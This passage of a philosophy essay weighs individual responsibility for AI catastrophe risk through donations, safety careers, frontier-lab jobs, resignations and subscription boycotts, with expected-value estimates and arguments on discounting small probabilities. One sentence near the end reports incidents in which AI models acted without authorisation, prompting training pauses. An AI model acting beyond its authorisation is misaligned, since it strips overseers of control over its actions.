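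Similarly, a high risk of AI catastrophe doesn't show that one person is likely to avert it. Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough to count anyway, because the outcome is still undecided and readers of the post are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Four degrees of separation isn't very reassuring, because if each of four people had a 1 in 100 chance of passing a message on, it would arrive once in 100 million attempts.

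One commenter replied that people usually mention the high risk when discussing what governments should do. Thornley agreed that if the risk is high, a government can probably reduce it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* is about public decisions, so its reply to the mugging objection may still hold. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, likewise suggest that the case for giving great weight to the far future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

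Other commenters compared AI safety with voting and cancer research, which few people would call cases of Pascal's mugging. One commenter thought the comparisons failed because everyone who votes helps to maintain democracy, whatever the result, and cancer researchers make several breakthroughs every year. In AI safety, the commenter thought, it is harder both to make a difference and to know whether you have made one. Helping to maintain democracy is a reason to vote, but it doesn't make a vote more likely to decide an election. The point about cancer research is stronger, because a field's many past successes give a newcomer some evidence of her own chances.

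### Estimates for donations and careers

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume, to be deliberately cautious, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years, and that spending $1 billion on safety would remove 1% of that risk. The $1 billion would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and a proportional share of $10,000 would lower it by 1 in 10 billion.

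According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares that donation with giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about 2.5 lives. If we count only people now alive, the donation to AI safety would save an expected 0.8 lives, so the malaria charity does more good. Kosonen calculates that the AI safety donation does more good if we also count future people and expect humanity to last at least 265 years. It would also do more good counting only people now alive if the risk were 5%, the median estimate in one survey of AI experts, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of that risk.

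For careers, Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to calculate a lower limit. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, assumed that

- the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.75%;
- each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of the risk;
- a new graduate will do the equivalent of 1.7 years of average research before advanced AI makes the work either unnecessary or useless;
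- only 30% of that contribution is work that nobody else would have done.

Hazem valued the career as equal to donating $13.6 million to charities that save a life for every $4,000, which would save 3,400 lives. The estimate includes future generations, for a total of about 90 billion people at stake, so it implies that the career has roughly a 1 in 26 million chance of averting a catastrophe.

Hazem attributed the 0.75% to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, but later learned that the group's estimate was 25%. Hazem now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The table includes both figures and leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

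| Contribution | Assumed risk | Chance of averting catastrophe | Expected lives saved among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 donation | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| $10,000 donation | 5% | 1 in 200 million | 40 |
| One new graduate's career | 0.75% | 1 in 26 million | 300 |
| One new graduate's career | 25% | 1 in 790,000 | 10,000 |
| $1 billion of spending | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

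The effect of research is the weakest input, because Hazem took the 5% from a suggestion in a forum comment and says nobody has measured it. An earlier estimate, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, divided the field's chance of success by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a career, and that an additional career probably adds less.

Better evidence will be hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says that randomised trials of such work are impossible and recommends using expert intuition only in moderation. Contributors to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* add that large funders have little incentive to publish their estimates and that few people want to criticise colleagues in a small field.

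For a whole country, the probabilities needn't be small. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk came from AI over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Besides Pascal's mugging, he discusses the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 for heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payout (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected payout is infinite. Someone who maximised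 expected value would pay any price to play, although she would win only $2 half the time. Monton thinks people who choose this way will very probably end up needlessly poor.

It isn't clear which probabilities are small enough to ignore. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day, which most people disregard. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he thinks people can reasonably choose different ones. Buffon would therefore ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, but Condorcet would count it. Monton's threshold is so low that he would count even the chance from the $10,000 donation.

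*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people already take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that dismisses work on the far future but not seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to hold that such work should come before everything else even if its chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

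Another argument against discounting uses a series of trades. Suppose you can do some good for certain, and each trade multiplies the benefit by ten but multiplies your chance of getting it by 0.99. Each trade seems well worth making. The 917th lowers the chance to below 1 in 10,000, so someone with Buffon's threshold has to refuse it, even though it offers ten times the benefit at almost the same chance. But accepting every trade also has an unattractive consequence, because it leaves you with practically no chance of doing any good, much like the victim of the mugging.

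Whether a probability is small enough to discount also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Kosonen notes that extinction this century may be likely enough to count, while extinction on 4 January 2055 is not. Similarly, a researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe in any particular month is much smaller than her chance of averting one at all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes before discounting. That seems sensible, but it requires deciding which outcomes belong together.

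Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different reason to ignore some small probabilities, which is that our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish them from zero. This seems a fair worry about a figure like 1 in 10 billion, because nobody has observed what $10,000 does to the risk of extinction. But Greaves and MacAskill got the figure by dividing up the effect of $1 billion. If we have good evidence that the billion would reduce the risk, we can't round the effect of every $10,000 down to zero.

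Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a middle position that doesn't require anyone to maximise expected value. The position relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

This can settle a choice between saving one life for certain and a small chance of preventing extinction, even though the certain option is more likely to save at least one life. That's because someone who cares about the total value in the universe is hugely uncertain about the rest of that total. If her uncertainty is wide enough, saving one life might raise the chance of reaching any particular total by no more than 1 in a billion. A 1 in a million chance of an astronomical gain can raise it by more, whatever the total. Tarsney concludes that people who want to maximise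 total value should count chances well above 1 in a billion, provided the stakes are large enough, though they may be free to ignore a chance like 10⁻³⁰. By this standard both careers in the table count, but the $10,000 donation doesn't if the risk is 0.1%.

### When everyone ignores the same chance

Kosonen's main objection to discounting small probabilities is that it can lead a group to disaster. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and 100,000 defence systems could each fire at it for a small cost. Each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody fires.

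AI safety could have the same problem. In the example of 10,000 careers that together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, everyone who used Buffon's threshold would ignore their 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference and choose another career. A commenter on Thornley's post made a similar point about the mugging. If many people can each take an action with a tiny chance of success, and the actions together would greatly lower the risk, there is something wrong with a rule under which none of them should act.

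*Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* points out a related mismatch when people impose risks, which is that discounting small probabilities for each person can give a different result from discounting them for the population. If a company exposed each of eight billion people to an independent 1 in 10 million risk of death, each person might reasonably ignore the risk, but about 800 people would die.

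Kosonen considers the proposal that a person should ask whether the *group* has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. On this proposal, the operators should fire, and people should take the effects of AI safety work seriously, because together they could lower the risk substantially. The proposal needn't require anyone to pay the mugger, because he either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that the payments achieve anything stays tiny even if everyone he approaches pays. The 10,000 careers also don't succeed or fail independently, but their combined chance of success is 10%.

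A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper raises the main objection, which is that an individual can't choose what the group does. If a consequentialist compares the results of her own options, it is hard to see why the probability attached to an option she doesn't have should matter to her. Rule consequentialists could answer that she should follow the rule that would work best if everyone accepted it. Another answer comes from evidential decision theory, on which she should consider what her choice indicates about the choices of people like her. The commenter doubts that either answer makes enough difference in ordinary cases. It is also unclear who belongs to the group, and odd that a person's reason to fire at an asteroid should depend on how many strangers face the same choice.

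Kosonen thinks her conclusion holds whether or not people should consider the group's chance. If they should, discounting small chances is no excuse for ignoring AI risk. If they shouldn't, discounting allows disasters that everyone wanted to avoid and could have prevented, which is a reason to reject it. The second part of the argument is less secure, because a defender of discounting might accept that a rule for individuals sometimes works badly for groups. In Budolfson's stampede example, each person is right to keep running, which suggests that even sensible rules can work badly for groups.

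### Would discounting excuse buying meat?

Ignoring small probabilities does little to excuse buying meat. Kagan's customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and McMullen and Halteman's has about a 1 in 900 chance, both well above Buffon's threshold. At Barrett and Raskoff's store, the chance is only 1 in 50,000, which is below the threshold. But Monton thinks that one person's similar choices over time should be judged together. Someone who buys 1,250 chickens at such stores over her life has about a 2.5% chance of affecting at least one order, which is above any plausible threshold.

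The same goes for drivers, but a safety researcher has only one career. If her chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, she can raise it above Buffon's threshold only by combining her choice with other people's, which requires Kosonen's more controversial proposal.

The stakes in the two cases differ less. The mugger can always promise a larger reward to make up for a smaller probability, but nobody needs astronomical numbers to defend a safety career. On Hazem's original figures, such a career would, in expectation, save 300 people who are alive today. Saving that many through a malaria charity would cost $1.2 million.

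### Work that might raise the risk

In Thornley's example, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but one commenter objected that people who work on AI safety also have a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger version of this objection to Hazem, arguing that the hard part is having a good impact, since even worthless research does harm by distracting people. Michael Dickens thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He advised people not to start a safety career unless they can explain why earlier work did harm and how theirs will avoid doing the same.

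If a career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, and 70% of such changes would be for the better, it lowers the risk on balance by (0.7 − 0.3)/100,000, or 1 in 250,000. At 55% the reduction is 1 in a million, and below 50% the career does more harm than good in expectation. Someone who has no idea whether the figure is above or below 50% has a worse problem than a small probability, because higher stakes increase the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

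Hilary Greaves calls a similar predicament *complex cluelessness*, in which someone has good reasons to think an act's unforeseen effects will be beneficial and good reasons to think they will be harmful, but can't tell how to weigh these reasons. Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that attempts to shape the distant future are especially prone to this. Researchers can check whether malaria nets have bad side effects, such as making mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, by studying places that already have them. Nobody can study past AI catastrophes like this. A company that builds advanced AI to stay ahead of less careful rivals might bring dangerous systems into existence before anyone knows how to control them. Even publicising a risk can give malicious people ideas.

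Friederich denies that focusing on the long term is a way to escape cluelessness, but he allows that it may be defensible if the risk of extinction is unusually high today. He also accepts that there may be some "no regrets" actions, though he finds it hard to think of any. An AI catastrophe might be only years away, so someone trying to prevent it needn't predict the effects of her work over centuries, but she would still have to predict how companies and governments will react.

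A researcher who stays out of the field doesn't guarantee a better result either, because she may leave a dangerous project without a critic. Her best response to Friederich is probably to choose work whose likely harms she can identify, and to change course if they appear.

### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could do harm even if it succeeds in delaying failure. They give the example of a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones than to help her fall from higher up.

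1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.
5. So we shouldn't introduce the safety measures.

Against optimists who deny the first premise, Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing every disaster takes much more precision than causing one. They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Suppose that an AI system without safety measures would certainly kill 10,000, and that the measures would make possible a more powerful system whose failure would kill all eight billion. The measures would then save lives in expectation only if they cut the more powerful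 system's chance of failure below 1 in 800,000.

That calculation assumes that the smaller disaster would end the danger. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but AI companies might repair the fault and carry on. Withholding safety measures would then add 10,000 deaths without preventing the later catastrophe, and the second premise would be false. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the related reply that we should look beyond the first failure, which they call holism. But their argument is much stronger if a limited disaster would persuade governments to stop dangerous development.

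Some safety work is unlike the climber's chalk. It may make an AI failure less harmful, as a padded mat does for a fall. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "mitigation". Other work, such as campaigning for a legal limit on how powerful AI systems may be, could keep companies from building systems powerful enough to do as much damage. Cappelen and colleagues' argument is most worrying for research whose main effect is to let companies release more powerful systems sooner.

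## Refusing to add to AI risk and contributing to safety

Someone who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe can do work that lowers the risk, or refuse to do things that raise it. The standard examples of collective harm differ in the same way. In Drops of Water, people decide whether to contribute to a rescue, while Sinnott-Armstrong's Sunday driver decides whether to add to a harm.

Most people think duties not to harm others are stricter than duties to help them. Killing a stranger to keep $4,000 is wrong, but few people think you do wrong every time you keep $4,000 that a malaria charity could have used to save a life. Consequentialists usually reject this distinction. For them, raising the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is as bad as lowering it by the same amount is good.

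Abstaining is also open to almost everyone. A person can avoid chicken, flights and AI products all at once, but she can't give the same hour or dollar to two causes. Contributing may also take skill. In *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, 80,000 Hours says that most people early in their careers need one to three years to gain relevant skills, and that some should work on other problems that suit them better. A donor who chooses malaria nets over AI safety therefore probably violates no duty, but an engineer who recklessly helps to build a dangerous model can't excuse herself so easily by pointing to her donations.

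A safety researcher or donor contributes to safety, an engineer who makes models more capable may add to the risk, and a customer who pays for a chatbot gives its developer a little revenue. One person's work can also contribute to safety and add to the risk at the same time. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. This technique helps developers control their models, but it has arguably also sped up the field by making the models more useful.

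### Will someone else take the job?

Replaceability matters most for the engineer. Suppose her job adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of catastrophe, and other people would make up 80% of her work if she resigned. Her resignation then lowers the probability by

20% × 1/100,000 = 1 in 500,000,

which amounts to 16,000 expected lives among the eight billion people now alive. The 80% could mean that the company has an 80% chance of finding someone equally good, or that it will certainly find someone who does 80% as much. The expected effect is the same. Consumers who give up chicken face a smaller offset, since an elasticity of 0.76 means that other people's purchases make up about 24% of the difference.

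The estimate should also include what her replacement would otherwise have done. If he comes from a rival AI company, the rival has a vacancy to fill, and the chain continues until some company hires from outside the field or leaves a post empty. If he leaves a job in AI safety, her resignation could raise the risk.

80,000 Hours thinks the argument from replaceability isn't very strong. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. But leaving it out of the calculation is also a guess, because it assumes that nobody would replace the applicant.

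If a company has 100 jobs and 500 equally good people want them, refusals change nothing until more than 400 people refuse. Any of the 500 who knew that most of the others would accept could truthfully say that her own refusal would be useless. Such a surplus of applicants is unlikely, at least for the most specialised jobs, because talent is scarce.

Jobs also differ in how much they add to the risk. 80,000 Hours thinks training larger models speeds up progress towards dangerous AI the most. Adapting finished models or building applications probably speeds it up less, although successful products attract investment that can pay for the next model.

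### George the chemist

In Williams's original story, George has just finished his doctorate. He has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

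So George's refusal would probably speed up the research and leave his family poorer, and a utilitarian should therefore tell him to take the job. Williams thought this answer ignores George's integrity. Each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is.

Complicity gives George another reason to refuse. On Katz's view, someone can contribute to a wrong without being pivotal, so the existence of a willing replacement doesn't clear George of complicity. Nefsky thinks people often confuse the inefficacy problem with the question of whether to join in harm that will happen anyway.

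Complicity is also a better argument for refusing than for contributing. Nefsky objected that people could show solidarity with the thirsty men by holding up a banner and keeping their water. But if George takes the job, holding up a banner won't stop him from being a maker of weapons. So any reason he has not to be one is a reason to turn down the job.

An engineer at a leading AI company contributes far more to its models than Katz's Carla contributes to dress sales. But the engineer is complicit only if the company is doing something wrong, and its defenders say it makes AI safer overall.

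Even if the company is doing wrong, avoiding complicity may not be a decisive reason to refuse. Suppose that a careless replacement would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million more than she would. Her refusal would then lead to 8,000 more expected deaths, and avoiding complicity hardly seems worth that. Complicity is a stronger reason to refuse when the replacement would do much the same work, because refusing then sacrifices little except her salary. 80,000 Hours similarly says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done either way.

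Companies can replace each other too. When the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's model Claude in early 2026, OpenAI announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

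### Should careful developers be at the frontier?

Some AI companies argue much as George's colleague does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls it reckless to build AI too fast, but thinks refusing to build it would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can make its competitors safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy Anthropic created in 2023 for handling dangerous capabilities influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones over the following year.

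Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. George could slow the weapons research by taking the job and working without much enthusiasm, but a company that wants to lead can't hold back its effort in the same way.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". He attributed this to a theory that no rival will act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the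 company*).

But every developer can use this argument. If two companies each believe the other is less careful, both will carry on, and at least one is mistaken. AI Impacts describes a similar problem among people deciding whether to use dangerous AI systems. If they all believe others will use these systems enough to destroy humanity anyway, even those who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead. They are like Kagan's 67 customers, each of whom knows that the other 66 will buy a chicken. Each is right about the others, but only because the others reason in the same way.

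The argument may still be true of a particular company, since one developer may be more careful than the rest and its departure could make things worse. But every company has a commercial interest in believing this about itself, so outsiders need some way to check. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, and that it has begun giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. However, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its safety policy in February 2026.

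A company at the frontier can also try to slow everyone down. Amodei now wants legislation to limit the pace of AI development, but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees, arguing that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland accepts the argument about less careful rivals only as a last resort. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

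Some critics tell engineers not to join any of the leading AI companies, even to work on safety. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. The second point proves little by itself, because one more engineer who makes models more capable may be just as unlikely to worsen them much, and the post doesn't treat that as an excuse.

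For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources in November. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

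OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If that is right, an engineer can't avoid adding to the risk by working only on models the public will never use. Employees who share these fears also can't answer a charge of complicity by saying they didn't know of the danger.

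### What resignations have achieved

Coxon left the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company, although he publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

Losing one researcher probably delayed Anthropic very little. The publicity mattered much more. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in two days. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British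 Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Coxon was only partly responsible for this. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention also grew because the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had recently turned against new data centres, which made them more receptive to bad news about AI. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, also credits good timing and a coordinated story in the *Wall Street Journal*. Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

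A public resignation is therefore something like a triggering case. Most attract limited attention, a few attract a great deal, and the person resigning can't tell in advance which hers will be. Averaging the view counts of the famous ones would exaggerate her prospects, because it leaves out everyone who quit unnoticed. But replaceability matters less here, because hiring someone to do Coxon's old job doesn't cancel his warning.

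Views don't necessarily lower the risk, though. Lichtenberg cautions that a belief can spread just because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Even if the warning was right, the companies were still developing stronger models when Mills reported on them in November.

Employees can also act without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300, by Nolan's count, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Nolan says that, partly in response to such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says OpenAI's staff have also won clarifications and commitments about its political activities.

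Someone who resigns gives up this kind of influence, and if the most worried people leave, their former colleagues may hear fewer objections. But people who leave can also go on to contribute to safety elsewhere. 80,000 Hours mentions Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project.

### Cancelling a subscription

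The best-documented boycott of an AI company is QuitGPT, which urged people to stop using ChatGPT and grew quickly after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Its organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that this figure includes people who only pledged to stop or shared the news on social media.

Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States rose by 295%. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). But ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, so the boycott doesn't explain most of its losses.

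Alberto imagines a much larger boycott in which ten million people quit and OpenAI loses 500,000 paying subscribers. This would cost the company about $10 million a month, which over a full year is 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn that year. A single customer paying $20 a month provides 1/125,000,000 of that revenue.

Even such a small share could matter if the stakes are high enough. Suppose that a year's work at a company with $30 billion in revenue raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that this added risk is proportional to its revenue. The customer's share is then

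0.01 × 1/125,000,000 = 1 in 12.5 billion,

or 0.64 expected deaths among eight billion people. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is probably far too strong, because investors also pay for AI development and may not notice a small fall in sales. If the true effect were a hundredth as large, her subscription would cause 0.0064 expected deaths. She could save that many lives by giving about $26 to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000.

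A consequentialist might therefore tell her to keep the subscription and donate a little more. Someone who thinks that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help could object that saving one stranger doesn't entitle her to endanger another. But driving to work also puts strangers at a small risk, and if she may do that, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to pay for a useful AI product.

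Cancelling also does less good if she switches to a competitor. Many of the boycotters moved from ChatGPT to Claude, which made sense as a protest against a Pentagon contract. But switching reduces the risk of extinction only if the money does less harm at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A customer who wanted to stop funding more powerful AI would have to pay neither company. If she only used the free version, quitting might save the company money, since answering her questions takes computing power.

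### Sinnott-Armstrong's principles applied to AI

Sinnott-Armstrong argued that no defensible principle forbids a Sunday drive. A customer who subscribes to an AI product is in much the same position as the driver. She intends no harm, hundreds of millions of people use the same product, and her payment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. If his argument excuses the driver, it probably excuses her too. She can also keep her subscription while campaigning for stricter AI laws, just as he thought drivers could campaign for laws against wasteful driving.

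The engineer is harder to excuse, even though her work is also usually neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe and she doesn't intend one. The main reason is the size of her possible effect. A researcher who discovers how to train much more capable models could do a great deal of harm alone, so her work may be more like the cyanide than the quart of water in Sinnott-Armstrong's flooding river. Her work is also unusual, because very few people build the most advanced models. Sinnott-Armstrong treated unusualness as a reason to call an act a cause, but his critics have shown that it is a poor test.

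Vance's repaired group principle, which forbids joining in severe and foreseeable collective harm when staying out requires little sacrifice, also counts against some engineers. An engineer who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone foresees a severe risk. She may give up a very large salary by leaving, but she can probably find another good job. She could answer that her company reduces the overall risk, and if it does, she isn't joining in a harmful activity. The principle is less demanding for a customer who has never heard of the danger or who needs the product for work.

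Employees who ask the government to slow AI development while they continue to build AI are following Sinnott-Armstrong's advice to drivers, which is to keep driving for pleasure while campaigning for laws against it. He also argues that citizens needn't fill in the cracks in a bridge their government has neglected. But unlike those citizens, these employees are helping to build the thing they want the government to deal with. They are responsible for how they do that work, even if they have no duty to do the government's job.

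His argument has little bearing on whether anyone must become a safety researcher or donate. Even if no principle forbids a harmless drive, people may still have a duty to help others. The bridge example suggests he would not require individuals to make up for research that governments fail to fund. But filling one crack in a bridge is useless if the others stay open, whereas a safety researcher has some chance of making a difference even if nobody else joins her.
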